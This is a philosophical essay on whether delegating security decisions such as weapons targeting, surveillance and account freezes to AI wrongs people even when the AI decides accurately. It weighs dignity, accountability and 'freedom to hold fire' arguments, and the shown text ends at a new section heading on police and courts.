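# Rights-based objections to delegating security decisions to AI systems

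## What does it mean to wrong someone by letting an AI decide?

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them pick out targets, watch public places and guard computer networks. Much of the debate concerns mistakes, such as taking a civilian for a soldier or flagging an innocent traveller. Some critics hold that letting an AI make such decisions wrongs somebody even if the AI decides well. They argue that the affected person may have a right to a human decision, or that the people a machine protects may become dependent on it, lose abilities they no longer use, or give up control over force that others exercise in their name.

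The security decisions at issue concern using force, detaining, searching, excluding or watching people, or judging whether a dangerous system is safe, and somebody makes them in order to protect others. *AI at the nexus of security and freedom* (Trusilo, 2026) discusses examples ranging from doorbells that recognise faces to the military tools Gospel and Lavender. According to press reports, these two tools flagged buildings and people in Gaza as possible targets and gave a human operator a recommendation with a confidence estimate. In April 2026 the US Department of Defense approved a targeting doctrine that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's account of internal documents.

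Imagine a country that has gone further. Its security ministry runs a national AI system that searches financial records, network traffic and sensor data for signs of an attack. The system ranks people for analysts to investigate. It also recommends arrests, and strikes in wartime, and an official signs each one before anybody acts. It freezes bank accounts, and a duty officer has ten minutes to cancel each freeze. It closes infected computer networks by itself, within a second. By the ministry's count, 20 of every 1,000 accounts the system freezes belong to innocent people, compared with 50 of every 1,000 frozen by the staff it replaced. Does anybody still have a complaint?

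### Harming and wronging

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein uses an example to show that a familiar class of wrongs involves no harm. While you are out, a stranger enters your home without damaging the lock and takes a nap in your bed. He wears clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and he leaves everything tidy. You are no worse off, but most people would still think that he has wronged you and that you in particular may complain of it.

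Harming people means making them worse off, while wronging them means violating what one owes to them in particular. One can wrong people without harming them. The reverse is also possible. Ripstein (2007) points out in *As if it had never happened* that a rival who lures away your customers harms you but, in law, does not wrong you. Courts have long drawn the same distinction. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an American case from 1835 excerpted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man had entered another's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge found no trespass, but the appeal court disagreed and held that the extent of the damage affects only how much the trespasser must pay.

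Police wrong a tenant in the same way when they search the tenant's empty flat without authority, find nothing and leave no trace. It is harder to say whether an otherwise lawful decision wrongs anyone merely because an AI made it, and the answer depends on why the napper wrongs you.

The nap seems to show that an act can wrong you without going against any interest of yours. The philosopher David Owens responds by positing a special kind of interest, an interest in its being true that people wrong you when they use your things without your consent. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, finds this response empty. Healey imagines that Sally claims you wrong a person on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme. When pressed, she replies that this person has an interest in your not singing. Her reply has the form of an explanation but none of the content, because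 nobody can see how the song could make the distant person's life go worse.

Healey's own proposal is that interests matter at one remove. He borrows from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People have interests in privacy and in running their own lives, so they could reasonably reject a principle that let others use their beds at will. They may therefore expect others to stay out, and a person who comes in wrongs them whether or not any interest suffers on that occasion. (Ripstein takes a different route, and grounds the wrong in your entitlement to have your own means subject to your own choice.)

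This gives us a useful test for objections to AI. Someone who asserts a right to a human decision is in Sally's position until they can name an interest that human decisions serve. They don't have to show that the interest suffered in the case at hand, only that people in general have reason to reject a principle allowing machines to decide. But the test also applies to a principle forbidding machines to decide. If the national system prevents attacks that its human predecessors missed, the people it would save may have reason to reject such a principle, and their reason is not obviously weaker.

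### Claims, and judging by results

Philosophers and lawyers usually analyse rights with a scheme from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) describes. Its central element is the claim. You have a claim that another person do something if and only if that person has a duty *to you* to do it. An employee has a claim to wages, and a child has a claim against everybody not to suffer abuse. Claims may be negative, requiring others to leave you alone, or positive, requiring them to provide something, such as protection. You can often waive a claim, so someone who naps in your house does not wrong you if you invited him in to do so.

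Hohfeld's other elements also matter here. A privilege is the absence of a duty not to do something, and a power is the ability to change what people may or must do, as a captain does by giving an order. You have an immunity against someone who lacks power over you. Some objections to AI decisions fit an immunity better than a claim. A person under arrest might argue that the law gave the power of arrest to officers, that no officer could pass it on, and that the arrest therefore has no more authority than being grabbed by a stranger. This argument is about who holds authority, so it does not depend on whether the arrest was accurate.

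Claims carry most weight in deontological ethics, which holds that some choices are wrong however good their results. Consequentialism instead judges choices by the states of affairs they bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes Transplant, the standard case for telling the two apart, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five dying ones. If only results count, and there are no further effects, the surgeon should do it, yet almost everyone recoils at the idea. On a rights-based form of deontology, the killing is wrong because the surgeon would be using the patient as a means without consent, and the patient has a claim against that. Such theories also explain why particular people have standing to complain, since the surgeon would have broken a duty to *this* patient and not merely made the world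 worse.

A consequentialist can care about rights, for instance by counting violations as bad results and trying to minimize them. On that view the national system looks like an improvement, since it acts against fewer innocent people for every thousand decisions. Deontologists resist this accounting, but they then face a problem known as the paradox of deontology. If violations are so bad, why is it wrong to commit one to prevent two? The usual answer is that the duties are personal, so each of us must refrain from violating rights even when a violation would reduce the total.

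That answer is weaker for the national system than for Transplant. Many of the mistakes that the system avoids are ones the state itself would have made through its staff, so a state that keeps the staff also acts against innocent people, and more often. An objection based on personal duty has to show that handing over the decision is itself a violation. The ban on using people as means does not automatically show this, because the ministry does not obviously *use* the owner of a frozen account any more when software picks the account than when a clerk does.

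### How much does the AI decide?

Delegation means giving a decision to another agent or system, either formally or by routinely following its advice. According to the history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), engineers have graded levels of delegation for decades, beginning with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Four levels are enough for most moral questions, and the national system has an example of each.

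- **Advice.** The system ranks or recommends options, and a human forms a judgement and decides. The analysts' list works like this. Such tools go by the name of decision-support systems.
- **Approval.** The system puts forward a particular action, and nothing happens until a human agrees, as with arrests and strikes.
- **Veto.** The system acts unless a human stops it in time. The duty officer with ten minutes to cancel a freeze has this role.
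- **Full autonomy.** The system acts and no human takes part in the individual decision, as when it closes a network within a second.

The military uses similar terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains those in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs American practice. A weapon with a human "in the loop" engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", operators can watch the weapon and halt it. An autonomous weapon, with the human "out of the loop", selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. American policy permits all three, provided that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government describes this standard as flexible, and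 it does not require manual control.

The same hardware can operate under different degrees of human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out an entire mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final call on each target. A change of orders could quickly turn the same drone into an autonomous weapon.

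Formal rules can also overstate what the human contributes. Suppose the official who signs the national system's arrest recommendations receives 400 in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If the official signs them all, the ministry has delegated the decision, even if the official is formally responsible for it. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 raised a similar concern about AI targeting, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists "meaningless approvals" as an open difficulty for civilian software agents that ask permission only at risky moments. One cause of such approvals is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking.

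A human may choose freely from a list that a machine has already narrowed. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that the whole chain of software leading up to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. In policing, too, an analyst who never sees the 50,000 people the national system left off its list has not decided to leave them alone.

People have always delegated security decisions to other people, but Green (2025) argues in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* that delegating them to AI raises a special problem. When one person hands a job to another, some human being still knows how to do it and can explain what was done, and nobody can take this for granted with AI. The contrast is probably too sharp, since experienced officers often act on hunches they cannot explain, although a court can still summon an officer and ask for an explanation.

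### Two kinds of objection

Better performance would answer the instrumental objection that delegation will lead to bad results, but it would not by itself answer the rights-based objection that delegation violates somebody's claim. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) cites a similar division by Amanda Sharkey, who separates arguments about whether autonomous weapons can obey the laws of war from arguments about whether anyone should use them even if they can.

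One can isolate rights-based objections by assuming that the AI decides at least as well as the humans it replaces. Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than weapons under human control, without taking a stand on whether this is true. They still object, because the laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but don't oblige them to, and machines would remove the human freedom to hold back. The assumption is close to what advocates expect. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

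Many complaints turn out to be mixed once one applies the assumption. Suppose the national system has frozen a bakery owner's account. If she complains that it confused her with a namesake, her objection is instrumental, and a system that confused fewer people would partly answer it. If she complains that nobody at the ministry can tell her why it happened, her objection could be of either kind. Perhaps reasons are valuable because they expose errors, in which case a low enough error rate makes them less necessary. Or perhaps a state owes reasons to anyone it treats this way, even if it acted correctly, and only then does her objection still hold under the assumption.

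Even an objection that withstands scrutiny can be outweighed. One person's claim to a human decision may have to yield when it conflicts with another person's claim to protection.

### Outcomes that appear good

The assumption is that outcomes *are* good. In practice a ministry knows only that they *appear* good, and defenders of delegation sometimes treat the two claims as equivalent.

The national system's figures show how. Its error rate for frozen accounts is 2 per cent, against 5 per cent for the old staff. But because freezing an account now costs almost nothing, suppose that the system freezes 5,000 accounts a year where the staff froze 1,000. The number of innocent people with frozen accounts has then doubled, from 50 to 100, while the rate has more than halved. (It may have stopped more attacks as well. The error rate does not reveal that either.)

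Some errors are never counted because the person harmed cannot prove them. If police detain a man because the system predicted that he would plant a bomb, he cannot prove that he never would have, and an official may in good faith record the case as a prevented attack. The system's own confidence score is a poor substitute for checking whether the prediction was right. As Trusilo remarks, a score of ninety per cent does not show what the system weighed or what the remaining ten per cent contains.

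Even an accurate count may cover the wrong things. Shany and Shereshevsky worry that autonomous weapons would systematically use force to the full extent that the law allows. Such a weapon could commit fewer violations than human soldiers while killing people whom soldiers would lawfully have spared, and a tally of violations would show only the improvement. Green imagines a world in which processes that nobody understands produce superior results. If people in that world have also lost the skill to do the work themselves, it is unclear who established that the results were superior.

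### Whose right?

A claim belongs to somebody, so a rights-based objection has to name the holder. There are four candidates, and their claims can conflict.

The most obvious claimant is **the person acted against**. This could be the owner of a frozen account, a suspect, a person targeted by a drone, or a passer-by recorded by a camera. They might have a right to a human decision as such, which critics often express in terms of dignity, or a right to a hearing. The claim does not depend on their innocence, and they usually have not waived it, since people do not generally consent to being targeted.

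**The official who no longer decides** might complain of losing a skill, or of having to sign off on choices the system has in effect already made. These complaints seem weaker at first, because officials hold their powers for the benefit of others, and an employer who reassigns a task does not normally wrong the person who used to do it.

**Protected citizens** have claims on both sides of the dispute. People whom the national system keeps safe may object that they now live under a power they do not control, which republican political theorists call domination, even if they are treated well. They also have a claim to protection, and a ministry that switched off the better system would owe them an explanation. Some philosophers doubt that positive claims like this one are determinate when no institution exists to meet them, but in this case one does.

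Finally, **the political community** might have a claim to govern the use of force in its name. Peoples are commonly said to have rights, but every claim corresponds to a duty in someone else, and it can be hard to identify who violated that duty here. If an unelected ministry installed the system in secret, the ministry is clearly the wrongdoer. If the voters chose it after an open debate, the community seems to have waived its claim, unless a majority today cannot waive it for the minority or for people not yet born.

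## Does a person targeted by a weapon have a right that a human decides?

Suppose the country with the national AI system goes to war. It launches a drone with instructions to attack enemy soldiers, and nobody supervises the drone after launch. The drone detects Marek, an enemy private, correctly classifies him as a combatant and kills him with a missile. Nearby, a human pilot sees Tomas, a private in the same unit, through another drone's camera and kills him with an identical missile. No civilian is near either man, and both attacks are lawful. Does Marek have a complaint that Tomas lacks?

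Many critics of autonomous weapons worry mainly about civilians, and whether a machine can tell them from soldiers. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that this worry misreads the law. Marek's case doesn't raise this worry. The laws of war allow his enemies to kill him, so if he has a right here, it concerns how they come to do it. People can have rights of this kind. The laws of war forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, even to soldiers, and international law forbids states that have the death penalty from carrying it out by stoning.

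But Marek suffered no more than Tomas did. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns, a lawyer who had served as the UN's Special Rapporteur on unlawful killings, grants that the method of death is the same whether a human or a computer releases the rocket. He still thinks that letting a machine decide wrongs the target, because permission to kill someone doesn't include permission to delegate that decision.

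### Justice and human judgement

One explanation is that lawful killing takes an act of judgement, which nobody performed in Marek's case. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, defends this view. Asaro is a philosopher of technology who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against these weapons. His argument goes roughly like this:

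1. A state may take a life only if someone with the authority to do so has judged that the killing is justified in that particular case.
2. Judging this means interpreting rules, weighing them against the circumstances and answering for the result, and only humans can do all of that.
3. Commanders may pass their authority only to another responsible agent, which a machine is not.
4. So a killing that no human has judged in the particular case is arbitrary, and it violates the victim's right to life.

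Asaro supports the second premise by arguing that the legal rules, unlike the rules of chess, need interpretation. For example, civilians who take part in the fighting lose their protection from attack, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has published three tests for when this happens. The person's act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause the harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. Applying these tests requires an understanding of tactics, causes and intentions.

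Asaro also wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could draw insight from conflicting readings of a case. That was reasonable then, but it is weak support for his argument now that language models routinely set out both sides of a legal dispute. His main claim doesn't depend on it. He separates the empirical question of whether machines can make these decisions from the moral question of whether they should, and holds that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a human. Even if software could tell civilians from combatants better than any human, he would have it advise a soldier, who would still decide.

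I think the first premise is harder to defend. Asaro models it on due process, by which he means the right to question a rule and its application to one's own case. A defendant in court can do this, but neither Tomas nor Marek could. Heyns himself notes that commanders may attack people because they belong to a category, such as the enemy's armed forces, whereas police must show that a particular individual poses an immediate lethal threat. The pilot saw a uniform and fired. If that counts as judging the particular case, it involves so little judgement that it's hard to see why a machine's correct classification falls short of it. If it doesn't count, Tomas has the same complaint as Marek.

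Asaro could fall back on his more modest claim that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians requires an attacker to consider the lives an attack might take, as well as to sort people correctly. On this reading, somebody should have considered Marek's life, even briefly, and nobody did.

### Death by algorithm

Heyns makes that thought central. He calls a death like Marek's "death by algorithm", and one can set out his main argument as follows:

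1. Everyone has a right to dignity, including soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill, and this right forbids others to treat them as mere objects.
2. An attacker treats a person as a mere object unless someone recognises that person as a human being in deciding to attack.
3. Machines cannot do this, because they don't understand what a life is or what it means to end one.
4. So leaving the decision to a machine violates the target's dignity, however accurate the machine is.

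Human Rights Watch similarly argues that the algorithms dehumanise their targets by reducing them to data points. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen defends a version that draws on Immanuel Kant's view that people have a worth beyond their usefulness to others. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, summarises Ulgen's argument that the weapons treat people as disposable objects rather than as rational beings with intrinsic value. Ulgen also argues that the weapons deny people's equality, because their users face no physical danger while their targets face more of it, and that they weaken the duty not to harm others.

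The point about equality applies to Tomas as much as to Marek, because Tomas's pilot sat in a control room and was in no more danger than the people who launched the autonomous drone. Only the objection about being treated as an object might give Marek a complaint that Tomas doesn't have.

Heyns also objects that whoever writes or activates the targeting software decides in advance, and in the abstract, that people who meet certain criteria will die. He compares this with the mandatory death penalty, which many regard as a violation of the right to life because the legislature sentences a whole class of offenders before a judge has considered any individual case. He also cites a German law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006, partly because of the dignity of the people on board, even though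 shooting down the plane might have saved many more people on the ground.

These comparisons show that we sometimes object to a decision procedure even when it would produce good results. They are imperfect because the passengers were innocent and the condemned prisoner is no longer a threat, so both have protections that Marek lost when he put on a uniform. But the complaint that nobody had the power to make an exception applies to his case as well as to the death penalty.

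### Mines, shells and programmers

Landmines and artillery shells do not recognise their victims as human beings, and a gunner firing from ten miles away may not know who the shell will hit. Asaro acknowledges that mines and certain guided missiles are precursors of autonomous weapons. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons do offend against human dignity but are not unique in this.

Defenders of the dignity argument could look for a relevant difference in what the attacker knows. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) stresses that people who activate an autonomous weapon don't know exactly whom or what it will strike, or where and when. This distinguishes them from the gunner, who at least knows where and when the shell will land, but not from a soldier who buries a mine. In all three cases, the attacker may know nothing about the person who dies.

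Alternatively, they could accept the comparison and say that mines and long-range shelling also wrong their targets, which would mean that armies have been violating this right for centuries. That is conceivable, since people also took centuries to see slavery as an affront to dignity. But the objection would then apply to much of modern warfare, and a ban on autonomous weapons alone would do little for Marek if his enemies shelled the road instead.

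Another reply is that Marek couldn't tell what had fired at him, so it can't have mattered to him. This is too quick. In Ripstein's example, the stranger who naps in your bed wrongs you even if you never find out. But there we can name the interest behind the rule, which is an interest in controlling your own home. Heyns offers two interests for Marek's case:

- **Hope.** Soldiers rarely get a chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity, but until now the possibility has never been entirely closed. Everyone who knows that they may one day face a machine has lost it.
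- **A good death.** People understand their lives as stories, and the ending affects what the whole story means. Heyns thinks that dying at the hands of a machine is a worse ending.

I find the second hard to assess, since being blown up without warning seems a bad ending whoever is responsible. The first is more promising, but it is partly a claim about how people feel, and other weapons produce similar feelings. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticisms Sharkey reports, agrees that civilians could live in such dread of autonomous weapons that it would violate their dignity, and says that piloted drones and remote-controlled missiles could have the same effect. He thinks that soldiers have less of a complaint than civilians, because they know what war involves and may have been able to opt out. (Marek may have been a conscript.)

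In a sense, humans did decide to kill Marek. Engineers wrote the criteria that he met, and a commander chose the road and the hour. Shany and Shereshevsky, who themselves oppose autonomous weapons, think this is a problem for the usual dignity arguments. If the programmers have made sure that the weapon attacks only lawful targets, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier at the front, who may also be firing at coordinates that a distant command centre has sent.

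Heyns concedes a lot here. He says that when a commander sends a weapon to a place without civilians, the human has made the decisions that matter for protecting civilians. When a programmer has set the weapon to find one particular face, the human has chosen the target. He even allows that humans might keep meaningful control if they only wrote the original program, provided they could override the machine and had enough time to do so. Nobody could override Marek's drone, so his death still counts as death by algorithm. But if someone had been watching with a working abort button and had let the attack go ahead, it might not have counted, even though Marek's experience would have been the same.

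### Who answers for the killing?

In the 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for each death in it. Taking responsibility for killing an enemy acknowledges that the enemy's life had value, and it is about the least that one side owes the other. But a sufficiently autonomous weapon leaves nobody to hold responsible, a problem others have called the responsibility gap. The programmers could not foresee what the weapon would do, the commander could not control it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

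Heyns says that in human rights law, the right to life includes a right to accountability when someone violates it, so failing to hold anyone accountable for a wrongful killing is itself a violation. A speaker in an interview published by the Global Campus of Human Rights uses made-up figures to illustrate the difficulty. If humans make mistakes in 40 per cent of their targeting decisions and computers in only 10 per cent, the speaker asks who answers for the computers' mistakes.

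Suppose that in 1,000 attacks humans would make 400 mistakes and machines would make 100, but that someone could be blamed only for the human mistakes. It would be strange to prefer the 400 just so that there was somebody to blame. I suspect most potential victims would choose the machines, though they might reasonably ask for both fewer mistakes and someone to answer for them.

They could probably have both, at least in part. The size of the responsibility gap depends on what "autonomous" means, and Sparrow notes in a later paper, *Robots and Respect*, that definitions vary enormously. Under the weakest definitions, an autonomous weapon only needs to do something significant without direct human oversight. Asaro observes that we hold drivers responsible for switching on cruise control, and we could treat a commander who launches such a weapon the same way. Under the strongest definitions,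 the weapon would be a moral agent with free will and could itself be held responsible. The gap occurs between these extremes, when a machine is too unpredictable for us to blame its users but not sophisticated enough to be responsible for what it does.

Armies could narrow the gap further by making a named commander answer for whatever a weapon does after launch. She would be launching it knowing that it would make some mistakes. Punishing her for one she couldn't have predicted may seem unfair, but she can at least owe the victims an explanation and an apology, and her state can owe them compensation. Heyns warns that if everyone in a long chain is responsible, then in effect nobody is, which seems like a good reason to name one person in advance.

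None of this gives Marek much of a complaint, because his killing was lawful and there is no violation for anyone to answer for. But Heyns thinks even a lawful killing should weigh on somebody's conscience. A commander who sends out a hundred drones might feel very little about each death, but so might a commander who orders a barrage.

### How much can dignity carry?

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer believe that campaigners should put dignity ahead of their other arguments. Their *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* begins by listing some of the others, including arms races, escalation, failures that cascade at machine speed, and weapons that don't fit into a chain of command. The dignity argument has the advantage of not depending on forecasts. Campaigners who rely on the claim that machines confuse civilians with soldiers will lose the argument as soon as machines stop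 doing so. Asaro's position, which Kahn (2022) calls prohibitionism, avoids this weakness if it rests on what people are owed.

Sharkey also wants a ban, but she thinks dignity is too ambiguous to be the only argument for one. The word can mean a worth that nobody can lose or a standing that humiliation can destroy, and people disagree about whether dignity is one right among others or the foundation of all rights. She gives the example of a South Korean university whose president responded to a threatened boycott by promising not to do research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The promise could mean that the university would avoid all military research, or only research on weapons that break the laws of war.

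Sharkey draws here on work by the lawyer Ariadna Pop. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the organisation's blog, Pop notes that some governments have taken up the language of dignity that Heyns and others use. According to Sharkey, Pop tried out two meanings of the word:

- **Autonomy.** If dignity is the worth that people have because they can make their own choices, then machines that kill people offend against it. But so does any force that interferes with people's choices, including the pilot's missile.
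- **Rank.** The philosopher Jeremy Waldron suggests that modern societies have extended to everyone the respect that once belonged to the nobility. It might then be insulting to die at the hands of something of lower rank. This would distinguish Marek from Tomas, but Pop points out that opponents of the weapons don't actually argue this way.

Sharkey prefers the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, and she sees no good reason to expect them to acquire the understanding they would need. This objection is clear enough to test, but it is instrumental, and engineers may prove it wrong. Technical improvements would not refute the appeal to dignity, but that appeal is hard to define. An objection that is both lasting and definite would have to identify something specific that a human brings to the decision and that more accurate machines would still lack.

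### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky think they have found a right for a person targeted by a weapon to have a human decide. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear view of an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot fascists, and "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'".

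The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several stories like this in *Just and Unjust Wars*, in a passage known for its "naked soldiers". Soldiers come across an enemy taking a bath, smoking a cigarette or enjoying the sun, and can't bring themselves to fire. Walzer stresses that the rules of war would have allowed them to shoot. Heyns adds the case of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal, but he escorted it to safety.

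Alex Leveringhaus, another philosopher, argues that a robot lacks what these men had, which is the ability to do otherwise and not shoot. He thinks that keeping this ability at the point where force is used is essential to remaining human in war. Shany and Shereshevsky take up his idea and connect it to the structure of the law:

1. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never require it.
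2. A human who controls a weapon can therefore decline to use it, for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason at all.
3. When an autonomous weapon attacks without human control, nobody can decline at that moment.
4. It matters to people's dignity, on both sides, that their fate isn't already settled and that someone could still choose differently.
5. So taking the human away offends against dignity, even if the machine obeys the law better.

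Shany and Shereshevsky's argument depends on a soldier being able to refuse, even on a whim. It avoids several of the earlier difficulties because it doesn't need the soldier to deliberate well, or even to think about the target. Unlike the older appeals to compassion, it doesn't assume that soldiers are kind. It also explains why the programmers' decision can't replace the soldier's, since the programmers have no chance to see the man with the trousers and change their minds.

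Some who raise this objection don't treat it as absolute. They accept that a state could be justified in using autonomous weapons if doing so would greatly reduce the suffering that war causes. The state would then have to show that the benefit makes up for what is lost.

This view is in some tension with Heyns's. Heyns complains that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, while Shany and Shereshevsky complain that they make outcomes predetermined. The two complaints are compatible if "predetermined" means that nobody can step in, whether or not anybody could have predicted the result. But then the loss is one of human control, and it's less obvious that Marek, who knew nothing about it, had an interest in that control.

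### Is mercy owed to the target?

Orwell would not have wronged the running man by shooting him. This follows from the first premise, because sparing a man is a gift if the law of war permits the attack and he has no other claim against it. The philosopher Maciej Zając concludes that combatants have no right to mercy. If he is right, it is hard to see how a machine could wrong Marek by taking away his chance of mercy.

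This objection is serious but not quite decisive, because a person can have a right to ask for something without having a right to get it. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, anyone sentenced to death may seek a pardon, but no government has to grant one. A state that abolished pardons would take something from condemned prisoners even if it had never pardoned anybody. Soldiers may have a similar claim to the presence of someone who could spare them when the decision is made. In Hohfeld's terms, Marek has no claim against the attack, but he might have a claim that only someone able to refrain may carry it out.

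The analogy is limited because a prisoner can send a petition that an official has to receive, while Marek didn't know the drone was there. Soldiers under shellfire also have no chance of mercy from the gunners, yet few people think the gunners violate a separate right by firing from too far away to see them. So if there is a claim to the possibility of mercy, either ordinary warfare constantly violates it or it applies only at close range, where an attacker would normally see the target.

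Applying Healey's test means identifying the interest such a claim would protect. One candidate is survival. Soldiers clearly have an interest in their enemies sometimes letting them go, but that interest depends on how many people are spared, and a more lenient machine could serve it better than humans do. The other is an interest in one's fate remaining open until the end. People may well have this interest, but I doubt it is strong enough to ground a right against this one kind of weapon, given how many other weapons are already used despite it. I tentatively conclude that the freedom to hold fire is valuable and that armies have good reason to preserve it, but that Shany and Shereshevsky have not shown that anyone owes it to Marek in particular.

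### Does human cruelty cancel the benefit?

Soldiers who are free to hold their fire, as Orwell did, are also free to commit massacres. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons idealise the human soldier as someone who perceives accurately and reasons well. Real soldiers are frightened, tired and sometimes vengeful. If critics count the times a soldier shows compassion, Heller says, they must also count the times a soldier feels none and deliberately kills a civilian.

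Some critics respond that their objection doesn't require humans to be ideal. They worry that machines don't fit the laws of war, which were designed around human capacities and limitations. They may be right, but that does not tell us how the two kinds of occasion balance out.

Shany and Shereshevsky give a different answer, based on the value of being able to choose rather than on a claim about compassion. They think this ability remains valuable even though people often choose badly. But soldiers who can choose to spare people can also choose to murder them, so an army that keeps humans in charge has to accept both possibilities.

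Some invented figures show why this is awkward. Suppose that human soldiers meet 1,000 lawful targets, spare 30 of them and kill the other 970. They also unlawfully kill 20 civilians. In the same situations, autonomous weapons kill all 1,000 soldiers and 5 civilians. The machines have then caused 1,005 deaths against the humans' 990. If we only count deaths, the humans did better. But the 30 soldiers whom the humans spared had no claim to be spared, while the 15 extra civilians whom they killed had one of the strongest claims there is. So in this example it is a concern for *rights* that favours the machines, and a concern for consequences that favours the humans. With other figures the machines might win on both counts, or on neither. (The claims of the people whom a better system would save need a fuller discussion than this.)

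### A machine that spares people

Shany and Shereshevsky admit that part of their argument would be weaker if engineers built the freedom to hold fire into the weapon, since it would no longer use all the force that the law allows, but they know of few concrete plans for such a weapon. They also worry that a machine trained to imitate human restraint might learn human vengefulness as well, and that its restraint would still be part of a program.

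To see what might be missing, imagine three versions of the drone that killed Marek.

- **The rule.** It never attacks soldiers who are washing, undressed or fetching water. Marek lives, and so does everybody else in his position.
- **The lottery.** It lets 3 per cent of its lawful targets go, at random.
- **The judge.** It considers each case as a whole and sometimes declines to attack, for reasons that its designers did not anticipate.

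It's hard to see why Marek should mind the rule, since it gives him a reliable exemption instead of a small hope of mercy from someone like Orwell. Humans also chose this restraint, though they did so months earlier when they wrote the rule.

The lottery keeps the outcome open until the last moment and spares people at the same rate as the soldiers in the example above. Yet it seems to lack what matters in the Orwell story, because nobody has seen the target as a fellow human being. If so, an open outcome isn't enough. The argument again depends on recognition and compassion, and again faces the objection that soldiers at a distance offer neither. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that a lottery isn't a choice, and that only an agent's ability to choose otherwise counts. They would then have to explain why the judge lacks that ability, which raises the disputed question of whether machines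 can be agents.

Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they can't refuse an illegal order, which suggests that a weapon able to refuse would be less of a problem. An essay from the University of Southern Denmark responds that stopping people from breaking the law is different from enabling them to comply with it. One could add that refusing illegal orders wouldn't have helped Marek or the man with the trousers, since the orders to attack them were legal. A weapon would have to refuse *lawful* orders to do what Orwell did, and armies might not want a weapon that does that.

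### Why advice may be different

Most military AI in use today recommends targets and leaves the attack to humans. Shany and Shereshevsky don't extend their objection to these decision-support systems, even assuming that officers usually follow the advice.

First, the officers presumably defer to the system because they believe it is better than they are at telling whether a target is lawful. Orwell had no doubt that his target was lawful, and his reason for holding back had nothing to do with the quality of his information. An officer could likewise trust the system completely on the legal question and still decide not to fire.

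Second, Shany and Shereshevsky require only a formal ability to choose. Soldiers have always faced pressure from superiors and comrades, and courts still hold them responsible for war crimes because they could have acted differently. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the pressure to follow a machine's recommendation is no different in kind. An officer under that pressure can still refuse, so the people on the list have not lost all hope.

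Asaro sets a higher standard. He thinks a human must be involved and must also have training, information and enough time to deliberate. Someone who watches a stream of targets and presses a button to approve each one "may be no better than an automaton". If the national system's strike recommendations reached the official who signs them as fast as its arrest recommendations did, the official would have little more than a minute for each. That would still meet Shany and Shereshevsky's standard, but probably not Asaro's.

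I think Asaro is closer to the truth, because of Shany and Shereshevsky's own examples. Orwell held his fire because he could see the trousers. The official sees only a name, a location and a confidence score. She is free to refuse, but nothing on her screen would prompt her to spare this person rather than the next one, and she is unlikely to refuse at random. If the possibility of mercy makes a human decision worth having, she needs both the power to refuse and some view of the person she is about to kill, as Tomas's pilot had. Such a rule would forbid some attacks that a human has formally approved, and it might permit an autonomous weapon that sends its operator a picture and waits for a reply.

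## Do people have a right to a human decision from police, border officials and courts?

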